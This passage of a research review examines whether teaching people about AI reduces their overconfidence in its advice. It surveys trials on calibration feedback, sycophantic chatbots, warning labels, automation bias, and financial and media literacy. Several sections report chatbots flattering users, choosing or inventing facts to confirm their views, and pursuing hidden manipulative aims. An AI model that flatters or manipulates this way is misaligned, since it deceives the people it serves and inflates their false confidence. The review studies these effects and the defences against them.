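An experiment without AI tested three ways of improving calibration among 241 people. Some had to give reasons why their guess might be wrong, some could bet on their guesses, and some first made 20 practice guesses. After each practice guess, they learned the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. Giving reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration, while betting did not. People who got no help had the least accurate confidence,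 but they thought it was more appropriate than people in the two improved groups thought theirs was.

The researchers then tested the feedback on 117 people who were advised by an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. Those given feedback were better calibrated than the control group before they saw the advice, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. They made fewer errors than the control group when the AI was right, but not clearly fewer when it was wrong. They made more errors when the AI's confidence was misleading, because they correctly compared the two confidence levels but the AI's was wrong.

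Part of this improvement may be practice. The feedback group had made 20 extra guesses and seen the answers, and its members got 78% right before any advice, more than the AI did. Ma and colleagues counted a wrong final answer after right advice as underreliance, and people who already know the answer make that error less often. The groups did not clearly differ on a stricter measure, accuracy in cases where the person and the AI at first disagreed. Feedback improved people's judgement of themselves, but the study does not show that they got better at judging the AI.

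Feedback can also teach people about a particular AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer science, logic and probability questions and then discuss five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and in the first four conversations it argued for the right one every time, half the time or never. All the students read that the assistant might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

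In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. On the fifth question, the assistant argued against the student's first answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% of those for whom it had been right on half of them, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong on all four. For each student, the researchers had chosen a question the student was unsure about, which partly explains the high figures.

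When students got no feedback on the correct answers, the assistant's record had no effect. Across the experiments, according to the paper, students who got feedback adopted a reliable assistant's answers 67% of the time and an unreliable assistant's answers 21% of the time. Students who got none did so 38% and 48% of the time. Without feedback, neither the warning nor talking to an assistant that was always wrong was enough for people to notice its errors.

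But feedback taught students how much to trust the assistant overall without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the fifth question of the first experiment, they accepted its answer in 76% of cases when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. After the assistant had been right four times, students accepted a false answer from it in 96% of cases. Having verified its good record for themselves made them easier to mislead. This is a problem for any course in which learners practise with a model and see that it is usually right.

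### Which kinds of teaching help

Teaching people only facts about AI has the weakest record. General statements that AI makes mistakes either changed little or made people reject good advice as well as bad. Facts seem more useful when they help people tell when to rely on AI, as with Chiang and Yin's text about unfamiliar data or the Australian materials about risky health questions. A teacher who wants people to get better at telling good advice from bad would therefore do better to explain that chatbots are unreliable on, say, obscure citations than to explain how they predict the next word.

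Practice in checking is more promising. The French workshop, which combined checking exercises with factual explanations, produced the clearest change in what pupils did. But because the pupils got both, the trial can't show which mattered. Finding out would require another group that heard the explanations without doing the exercises.

Seeing an AI make mistakes is not enough by itself to stop people from relying on it too much. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong, but many continued to copy it. Komissarov's proposal to let learners suffer from an AI's mistakes would therefore have to include an explanation of how learners could have recognised those mistakes.

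Feedback has the best evidence, but it affects only the judgment it addresses. Feedback on people's own guesses improved their calibration, and feedback on an assistant's answers changed how much they trusted that assistant. Shaw and Nave's participants showed the largest gain in discrimination, but they received payment as well as feedback. Outside an experiment, users seldom learn promptly whether an answer was right, so a course would have to supply practice questions with known answers, and the habit might not last after the course ends.

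*From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, a trial due to finish on December 18, 2026, may help separate the effect of teaching from the effect of payment. It compares students who have no AI, AI alone, AI with training, and AI with both training and incentives. The training covers prompting techniques and the trial aims to raise attainment, so it may show little about whether students recognise wrong answers.

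Confidence has received much less attention than acceptance of advice, and researchers have mostly tested people soon after teaching them.

| Trial | Time between teaching and test | Confidence in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | None | Agreement on a five-point scale, not comparable with accuracy |
| Vicente and Matute | None | Not measured; participants estimated the AI's error rate instead |
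| Clerc and colleagues | Two days | Three-point rating before each query, used only to adjust another result |
| Ma and colleagues | None | Percentage compared with accuracy, before people saw the AI's advice |
| Xiong | From a few days to less than six weeks | Not among the registered outcomes |

None of these trials tested people months later. Pupils who ask good follow-up questions two days after a workshop may have stopped by the next term.

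None of these trials directly tests whether teaching reduces overconfidence from AI advice. That would require comparing confidence with accuracy after people have seen AI advice, in groups with and without lessons. A course could make people reject more wrong advice and still leave them just as sure of the wrong answers they accept.

That remaining error was large in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, even though the students had read a warning and had learned after each of their first four conversations whether the assistant was right. On the fifth question, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after they talked to the assistant, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers treat 0% confidence as a coin toss, so these students expected to be right about 60% of the time before the conversation and about 88% after it. Their overconfidence grew from about 10 points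 to about 41. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked the questions on which students were least sure.

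## Whether knowing that an AI flatters protects people

Sycophancy is a simple test of Premise 2 of the argument for education, that teaching can correct overconfidence from AI advice. Most AI errors are hard to spot without knowing the subject, but a sycophantic AI errs in a predictable direction, towards what the user already thinks. A user who knows this could give its agreement less weight. In experiments, people who knew about sycophancy were usually influenced about as much as people who did not, although in theory this knowledge removes most of the harm.

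### How much an agreement should count

Suppose a user is 60% sure of something and asks an adviser. An honest adviser is right 80% of the time, so it agrees with the user 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong. A flatterer always agrees. If *f* is the chance that the adviser is a flatterer, Bayes' rule gives how much one agreement should change the user's confidence.

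new odds = old odds × [*f* + 0.8(1 − *f*)] ÷ [*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)]

The user's old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

| What the user believes about the adviser | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Confidence after one agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 4 | 86% |
| 10% chance of flattery | 2.9 | 81% |
| Even chance of flattery | 1.5 | 69% |
| Certainly a flatterer | 1 | 60% |

If the chance of flattery is 50%, a user who assumes the AI is honest ends up overconfident by more than 16 percentage points. Knowing about flattery helps, but a vague warning may not help much. Someone who has heard that chatbots flatter, and guesses that the chance is 10%, still ends up 81% confident.

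The user must also avoid counting the same agreement more than once. Someone who allows for a 50% chance that the AI is flattering them, but asks the same question five times and treats each answer as new evidence, will reach 92% confidence. Their confidence should have stayed at 69%, because the repeated answers add no information.

Knowing that an AI flatters does not tell users what its honest opinion would have been. The user who is certain of flattery stays at 60%, which avoids overconfidence, but learns nothing about the question. Users should also discount the AI's answer only when it agrees with them. A flatterer never disagrees, so a disagreement must come from an honest adviser and should lower the user's confidence to 27%, however suspicious the user was. Teaching people to doubt everything an AI tells them would lead them to discount its disagreements, which are its most informative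 answers.

### Rational users who do not know about the bias

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) extend this reasoning to long conversations and many possible explanations. In their model, a user starts with some evidence and spreads belief over the explanations that fit it. The user then picks one explanation, favoring more probable ones, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot replies with an example drawn from the real world, while a sycophantic one replies with the kind of example the user's explanation predicts. The user treats the example as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule.

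Evidence from the unbiased chatbot gradually favours whichever explanation is closest to the truth, but the average user of the sycophantic chatbot learns nothing. A user believes explanation *h* with probability *p*(*h*) and expects to see example *d* with probability *p*(*d*). The sycophantic chatbot takes its examples from the user's own beliefs, so it also produces *d* with probability *p*(*d*). Bayes' rule divides by the same *p*(*d*), so the two terms cancel when the user's updated beliefs are averaged over the examples, leaving *p*(*h*).

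average new belief in *h* = Σ [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*)

Individual users still become more certain of an explanation as they keep seeing examples that suit it. Suppose the initial evidence makes the true explanation 30% likely. After a long conversation, about 30% of users will be almost certain of the truth and the other 70% almost certain of something false. Across all users, confidence is close to 100% but accuracy is about 30%, so they are overconfident by about 70 percentage points.

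These users reason correctly, and their only mistake is a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its examples. That counts against premise 1, which blames human judgment, but supports premise 2, because a lesson could correct the belief. Users who knew that the chatbot had chosen its examples to fit their views would ignore them.

Batista and Griffiths tested the analysis on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely it was that their guess was right. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that followed the rule. To someone who had guessed "increases by 2", it might show 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

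| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants and make them feel clever, and 11.8% found the rule, so praise did no visible harm beyond that of the ordinary chatbot. The harm seems to come from the choice of examples, which is harder to notice than compliments.

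The experiment has limitations. Participants who saw fitting sequences were not significantly less likely to find the rule than those who saw contradicting ones. Dropout was also uneven, since 16% of the random-numbers group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw fitting sequences. No group was told about the bias, so the experiment measures only how it affects people who are unaware of it and did not test whether knowing about it protects them.

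### Rational users who know about the bias

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who knows that the chatbot flatters. They simulated conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer. In each round, the user states an opinion, picking each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and reports on one of them. With probability π, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion they just stated, making it up if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. The conversation counts as a delusional spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false answer within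 100 rounds.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 flattery rates from 0% to 100%. Users who took the chatbot to be impartial spiralled more often as the rate increased, and half did when it always flattered. Informed users first assumed every rate was equally likely, then estimated the real one from the chatbot's behaviour. They spiralled much less often than the first group at every rate, but at rates between 10% and 50% they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

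From 60% upwards, the informed users' risk declined, because constant agreement reveals a flatterer. The same happens in the example with the 60% belief if an adviser with an even chance of being a flatterer reports five independent findings that all support the user. The user's confidence should then be 67%, slightly lower than after a single agreement, because an honest adviser would probably have found something unfavourable by then. Moderate flattery is therefore more dangerous than blatant flattery for someone who knows about sycophancy.

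Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could choose which facts to present but could not invent any. Uninformed users spiralled less often with this chatbot than with one that made things up, but it was more dangerous for informed users, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than invention.

The result is better for education than the paper's title suggests. An ideal reasoner with a correct picture of the chatbot must be well calibrated, so at least 99% of the beliefs they come to hold with 99% confidence are true. Informed users can therefore spiral in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the flattery rates they consider possible. Uninformed users are the ones whose confidence far exceeds their accuracy. Chandra and colleagues stress that a small risk still matters at scale, citing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark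 that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

These results come from simulation, so they show that informed users can spiral under the chosen numbers, though the researchers report that the pattern does not depend strongly on those numbers. The simulated users are generously assumed to know exactly how a flatterer picks its replies and how strongly each fact bears on the question. They are unsure only how often the chatbot flatters. However, they have no other source of information, which makes flattery harder to resist. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but this applies only to people who rely on the chatbot alone. Someone who also asks a doctor about the vaccine could do better.

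### Trials of warnings

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), reports a trial in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the chat saying only that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and another group saw the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

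Telling people plainly that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, made it seem less objective and made people less inclined to use it again. They did not clearly change people's belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering AI without reducing its influence, and may give a false sense of protection.

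The contrast is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations with the two warnings, not much less than their trust in the chatbot's competence, which fell by 0.11. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For belief in being right, the uncertainty ranges reached 0.19 and 0.20, so the trial could not rule out an improvement of that size. The trial also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it does not show how much of an effect the flattery had for a warning to reduce.

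Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings might have failed. One is that a warning affects how people judge the AI when they stop to think about it, whereas flattery may work through their feelings. Another is that a warning may make people wrongly believe they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more. They also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

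*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying that language models can sound confident, may have been instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. Without the notice, people moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's position. The notice cut this by about 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

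The warnings about flattery had roughly the opposite result, lowering trust but leaving influence much the same. The direction of the argument may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against the user's view, or in a random direction if the user was near the middle of the scale, so a warned user could resist by keeping their existing view. To resist a flatterer, people have to become less sure that they are right, which is harder and less pleasant. The political experiments also cannot show whether the notice improved anyone's judgment, because the issues had no correct answer and the notice may have made good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

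Flattery may also do less damage than those who warn about it assume. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and charitable giving. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations and made them slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A more flattering version moderated people's leanings less, but did not push them further towards those leanings than having no chatbot did.

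The chatbot apparently raised enough overlooked points to outweigh its bias. Someone who had learned to ignore it because it flatters would have lost that benefit. Participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI were not affected differently from the rest, which suggests that knowing about the problem neither protected them nor put them off. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not control who was aware of the problem.

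### A lesson in critical prompting

Users can learn to ask in ways that produce less flattery, instead of learning to discount it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested a lesson of this kind in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* on 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance in imagined survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing their ranking with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after it.

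All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for their own bias and for the AI agreeing with them, along with five techniques, such as leaving their assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

The AI's advice depended heavily on participants' initial rankings, which contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen. For each additional wrong item in a participant's ranking, the AI's recommendations contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average. Participants whose errors the AI repeated ended with worse final rankings.

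After the lesson on sycophancy, the AI was much less likely to repeat a wrong item in the position where the user had put it. The odds fell to about a quarter of what the other group's change would have predicted. But the AI repeated users' wrong items somewhere in its ranking as often as before, and final rankings did not improve.

Even the reduction in copying should be interpreted with some caution. The group that got the lesson started out higher on a related measure, how closely the AI's order for the wrong items followed the user's, so part of its later fall on that measure may have been a return to normal. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy in the first video, the trial tests what extra techniques add to awareness, not the effect of awareness itself. Koyuturk and colleagues did not report how confident people were in their rankings.

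They suggest that some of the copying may not be flattery. A language model is more likely to use words already in the conversation, so it can repeat a wrong item simply because the user mentioned it. If that is the cause, asking the model to be critical would not remove it.

### Why awareness may not be enough

A general warning about flattery does not identify which sentences are biased. Someone who reads "you were right to leave the party early" under such a warning knows that the chatbot would probably have said so even if they were wrong, but also that they may have been right. Many people also do not notice heavy flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2025), a study of 24 people, most participants failed to detect excessive sycophancy, and those who worked with the sycophantic chatbot corrected fewer of their own misconceptions.

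More specific information seems to help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some, the interface marked manipulative passages in the chatbot's messages, named the tactic and explained what it might be for. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no marks. The comparison group received no warning, so the trial cannot show how much more the marks helped than a general warning would have. The chatbot also pursued a secret goal rather than agreeing with whatever the user thought, so the result may not apply to flattery.

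People may be able to resist a tactic without noticing it. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, alerts that appeared at the relevant moment made people comply less with a manipulative chatbot, but did not measurably increase how often they flagged manipulation or said they had been aware of it. Teaching people about manipulation beforehand did not raise their reported awareness either.

People may also watch for the wrong thing, because they tend to associate flattery with a warm tone, while much of the persuasion comes from arguments and selected facts. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) analysed spoken conversations about feminism between GPT-4o and British participants. The model was sycophantic in nearly all of them. Its sycophancy was associated with how participants experienced the conversation, but not with changes in their opinions. However, because sycophancy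 varied so little between conversations, an effect on opinion would have been hard to detect.

People may also keep using an AI they know is flattering them because they enjoy it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that most users who preferred a sycophantic AI did so because it made them feel understood, not because of its advice. The warning banners did not reduce that feeling. Research by Chan and Sengupta (2010), cited in the banner trial, found that flattery between people also continues to affect those who recognise it as insincere. Chandra and colleagues mention two users who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy during delusional conversations but carried on. They also quote a participant in another study who thought a chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way".

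People tend to believe what they would like to be true, a tendency called motivated belief, and this makes agreement harder to discount than other biased advice. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to have been right, and can accept that chatbots flatter while still thinking the chatbot is right this time. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Yet Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), concluded that anyone can be susceptible, not only people who know little about technology.

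If people who know that an AI flatters are still swayed because they can't locate the bias, practice with examples where it is marked might help. But more information will do little if they are swayed because they like being agreed with. A course would then have to change what they want from a chatbot.

### Teaching that remains untested

Hiding one's opinion from the chatbot is a promising habit to teach, because a chatbot can't easily flatter a view the user hasn't stated. *Ask don't tell* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. Sycophancy also increased as the user sounded more certain, and when the user spoke in the first person. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. "Is this contract clause enforceable?" should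 therefore get a less sycophantic answer than "I'm sure this clause is enforceable". These results describe how models respond. It is unknown whether people who learn the habit keep it up, and whether their confidence then matches their accuracy better.

Users could also ask for the opposing case. Koyuturk and colleagues' lesson came close to this by telling people to ask for criticism, but that was one of five techniques, and the researchers have not yet analysed which ones participants used. A chatbot told to argue against a belief will do so whether the belief is true or false, so its disagreement is no evidence against it. In the example with the 60% belief, only an unrequested disagreement justified a fall to 27%. A requested counterargument is useful only for the facts and reasons in it, which the user must still be able to judge.

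Asking for evidence without revealing a view might work better than revealing one and asking for objections. In the number puzzle, 29.5% of participants found the rule when shown sequences chosen without regard to their guesses, compared with 14.1% when the sequences were chosen to contradict them. However, the researchers controlled the evidence in the puzzle, and participants had only to look at it.

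In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. On a standard test, the version told to put accuracy above agreement kept to the truth under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. But participants found this version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it less. They were also more likely to become less confident in their opinions after talking to it, which may be what an overconfident person needs but does little to reward people for seeking accurate advice.

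A fair trial of these habits would randomly assign people to learn one of them, to read a warning or to learn nothing. Some would start out right and others wrong, and all would rate their confidence before and after talking to an ordinary chatbot. A useful lesson would make the people who started out wrong less confident, but not those who started out right.

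## What training against overconfidence has achieved in other fields

Most trials of AI lessons tested people within minutes or days, so they cannot show how long the effects last. Researchers in other fields have trained people to judge their own certainty, supervise automatic systems, manage money and recognise false news, and some followed thousands of people for months or years. Their results suggest how much a course on AI could achieve and where it would probably fall short.

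### Calibration and forecasting

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgments followed by detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

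Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) offer an explanation that fits such fast learning. People are right more often when they feel surer, so they can monitor their own knowledge to some extent. Their mistake may be in how they turn that feeling into a number. Someone who learns that their "90% sure" answers are right 70% of the time can start saying 70%. This improves calibration but not discrimination, because they still feel surer of the same answers. Stone and Opel (2000) trained the two skills separately, using slides of artworks. Feedback on people's confidence improved their calibration, while teaching them about the art improved their discrimination.

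The best evidence that a short lesson can have a lasting effect comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a 45-minute module on probability. The module taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for traps such as overconfidence. Volunteers then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) compared trained and untrained volunteers using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes.

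Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

An outcome is coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table shows average scores for people who worked alone.

| When they made the forecast | Year 1, untrained | Year 1, trained | Year 2, untrained | Year 2, trained |
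|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Trained forecasters scored 6% to 10% better than untrained ones. They were less overconfident and also better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, an improvement one would not expect from feedback on confidence alone. The evidence for better discrimination was stronger than the evidence for better calibration. Working in a team often helped more than the training module. In the last week of a question in Year 1, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone (lower is better), though the teams had also had lessons in working together.

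The main doubt is whether a 45-minute module would help other people as much. All the volunteers had a degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they had completed about two hours of tests to enter the tournament. They could reopen the module whenever they liked, and they saw their own Brier scores throughout. Untrained forecasters also saw their scores, so the module helped beyond what feedback did. But the tournament can't show whether the module's effect would have lasted eight to ten months without feedback.

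Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly find out whether they were right, which suggests that feedback may help prevent overconfidence.

### Operators of automatic systems

Research on automation bias distinguishes omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation. People who take a chatbot's bad advice mostly make commission errors.

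Telling people that a machine is fallible does little to stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight task. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. Six times, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. On average, students followed it in 3.9 of the six cases, and only one student never did. Yet they underestimated the aid, thinking its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students with the aid still responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so teaching them to ignore it would have lowered their scores.

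Making people answerable for their decisions may work better than warning them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

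*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) tested whether trainees should experience a machine's failures instead of only hearing about them. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half the students. For the other half, it failed to report two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed one.

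| The aid's failure in the test | Error rate, students who had only heard about failures | Error rate, students who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Experience protected students against the first missed alarm, although the percentages come from only about ten people in each group. By the second missed alarm, the other students had caught up, because they had learned the same lesson from one failure on the job. Neither group had learned to doubt the diagnoses. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, trainees exposed to wrong diagnoses then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Each kind of failure therefore seems to need its own training.

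About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Practice in checking readings would have helped these students only if it also taught them what the readings meant.

Training can reduce some errors from automation bias, but it does not appear to eliminate the bias. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) found that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A hospital deciding whether to buy a course needs to know how many errors would remain, and experiments with a few dozen students give only a rough answer. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012)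 offers trainers some hope, because it found that experiencing failures affects people's behaviour more than experiencing reliable performance.

### Financial education

Financial education is the closest precedent for a national AI literacy programme. Governments adopted it because financial products had become too complicated for many customers, and dozens of countries now teach it.

In *Financial Literacy, Financial Education and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2013), Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer combined 201 studies and found that courses explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behaviour. In the 15 randomised trials, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. People who scored well on tests of financial knowledge managed their money better, but that link shrank considerably when the researchers accounted for traits such as confidence in looking for financial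 information and a habit of planning. For the same reason, surveys that link AI literacy to careful use of chatbots may exaggerate what a course can do.

They also found that the effects faded. In their statistical model, one hour of teaching just before a decision had as much effect as 12 hours ten months earlier, and even 24 hours had no detectable effect after about 18 months. They therefore recommended "just in time" education, such as a lesson on mortgages for people about to take one out.

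Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised trials with over 160,000 people. Courses raised financial knowledge by 0.20 standard deviations and improved behaviour by 0.10. A person at the 50th percentile would move to about the 58th in knowledge and the 54th in behaviour. On average, courses involved about 12 hours of teaching, and results were measured seven months later. The average cost was $60 a person in the 20 papers that reported it.

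Part of the disagreement is about how to express the same result. A standardised effect *d* between two groups of equal size corresponds to this share of variance explained:

share of variance explained = *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4)

For *d* = 0.10, the share is 0.25%, which sounds almost as negligible as 0.1%. Kaiser and colleagues argue that such percentages make useful programmes look worthless. They note that a typical successful teaching reform in developing countries explains only 0.36% of the variance in learning but is worth more than half a year of ordinary schooling. The rest of the disagreement comes from the newer trials. In the earlier review, the average effect on behaviour in randomised trials was about 0.02 standard deviations. Kaiser and colleagues found an average of 0.065 using a similar method, and 0.10 when they allowed for real differences between programmes.

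They also questioned the finding that effects fade quickly, which rested on only 29 observations.

| Time from course to measurement | Randomised trials | Effect on behaviour (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 34 | 0.099 |
| 6 months or more | 28 | 0.071 |
| 1 year or more | 18 | 0.088 |
| 18 months or more | 10 | 0.065 |
| 2 years or more | 7 | 0.057 |

The later rows are subsets of the second one. They show some decline but no collapse, although few trials lasted long enough to settle the question and many relied on self-reported behaviour. Kaiser and colleagues also cite studies of American states that made personal finance compulsory in high school, where credit scores rose and fewer young people defaulted on their debts. One study found no such effect from requirements from 1957 to 1982, which often meant only a single lecture by someone from a bank. A ministry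 that makes AI literacy compulsory could end up with similarly minimal teaching.

In *Against Financial-Literacy Education* (2008), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argues that financial products change too fast for teachers to keep up, and that firms can spend far more than educators to reach consumers. For some people, courses seem to raise confidence without improving ability, which would be a particularly bad outcome for a course against overconfidence. Willis also argues that relying on education lets others blame consumers for their losses and weakens demands to regulate the market. Kaiser and colleagues' results rebut the claim that courses do not work, but not the argument about blame, because a course can improve people's behaviour slightly and still serve as an excuse for leaving harmful products on sale.

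### Media literacy

A lesson on false news can teach people to recognise it or make them distrust all news. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested Facebook's tips for spotting false stories. People who read the tips believed both false and mainstream headlines less, but their belief in false ones fell more. The gap in belief between the two grew by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online. The American effect was still measurable several weeks later. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

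Other researchers doubt that such lessons help people tell true information from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed experiments with games that teach the tricks of misinformation by having players use them. They found that the games made people more likely to call any item false, whether or not it was. Leder and colleagues (2024) later reported that adding exercises with feedback to such a game did help players tell true from false. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that common remedies, including media literacy tips, reduced belief in both true and false information in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

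General distrust does more harm when falsehoods are rare. Suppose a lesson makes people accept 6% fewer of the false headlines they see and 3% fewer of the true ones. If half of 1,000 headlines are false, readers reject 30 more false ones and 15 more true ones. If only 5% are false, they reject 3 more false ones and about 28 more true ones. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. A lesson can appear to work in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, yet make people's decisions worse in ordinary use, unless they check the answers they doubt and then accept the good ones. Lessons that only make people suspicious will do more harm as models become more accurate.

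### Building competence or changing the environment

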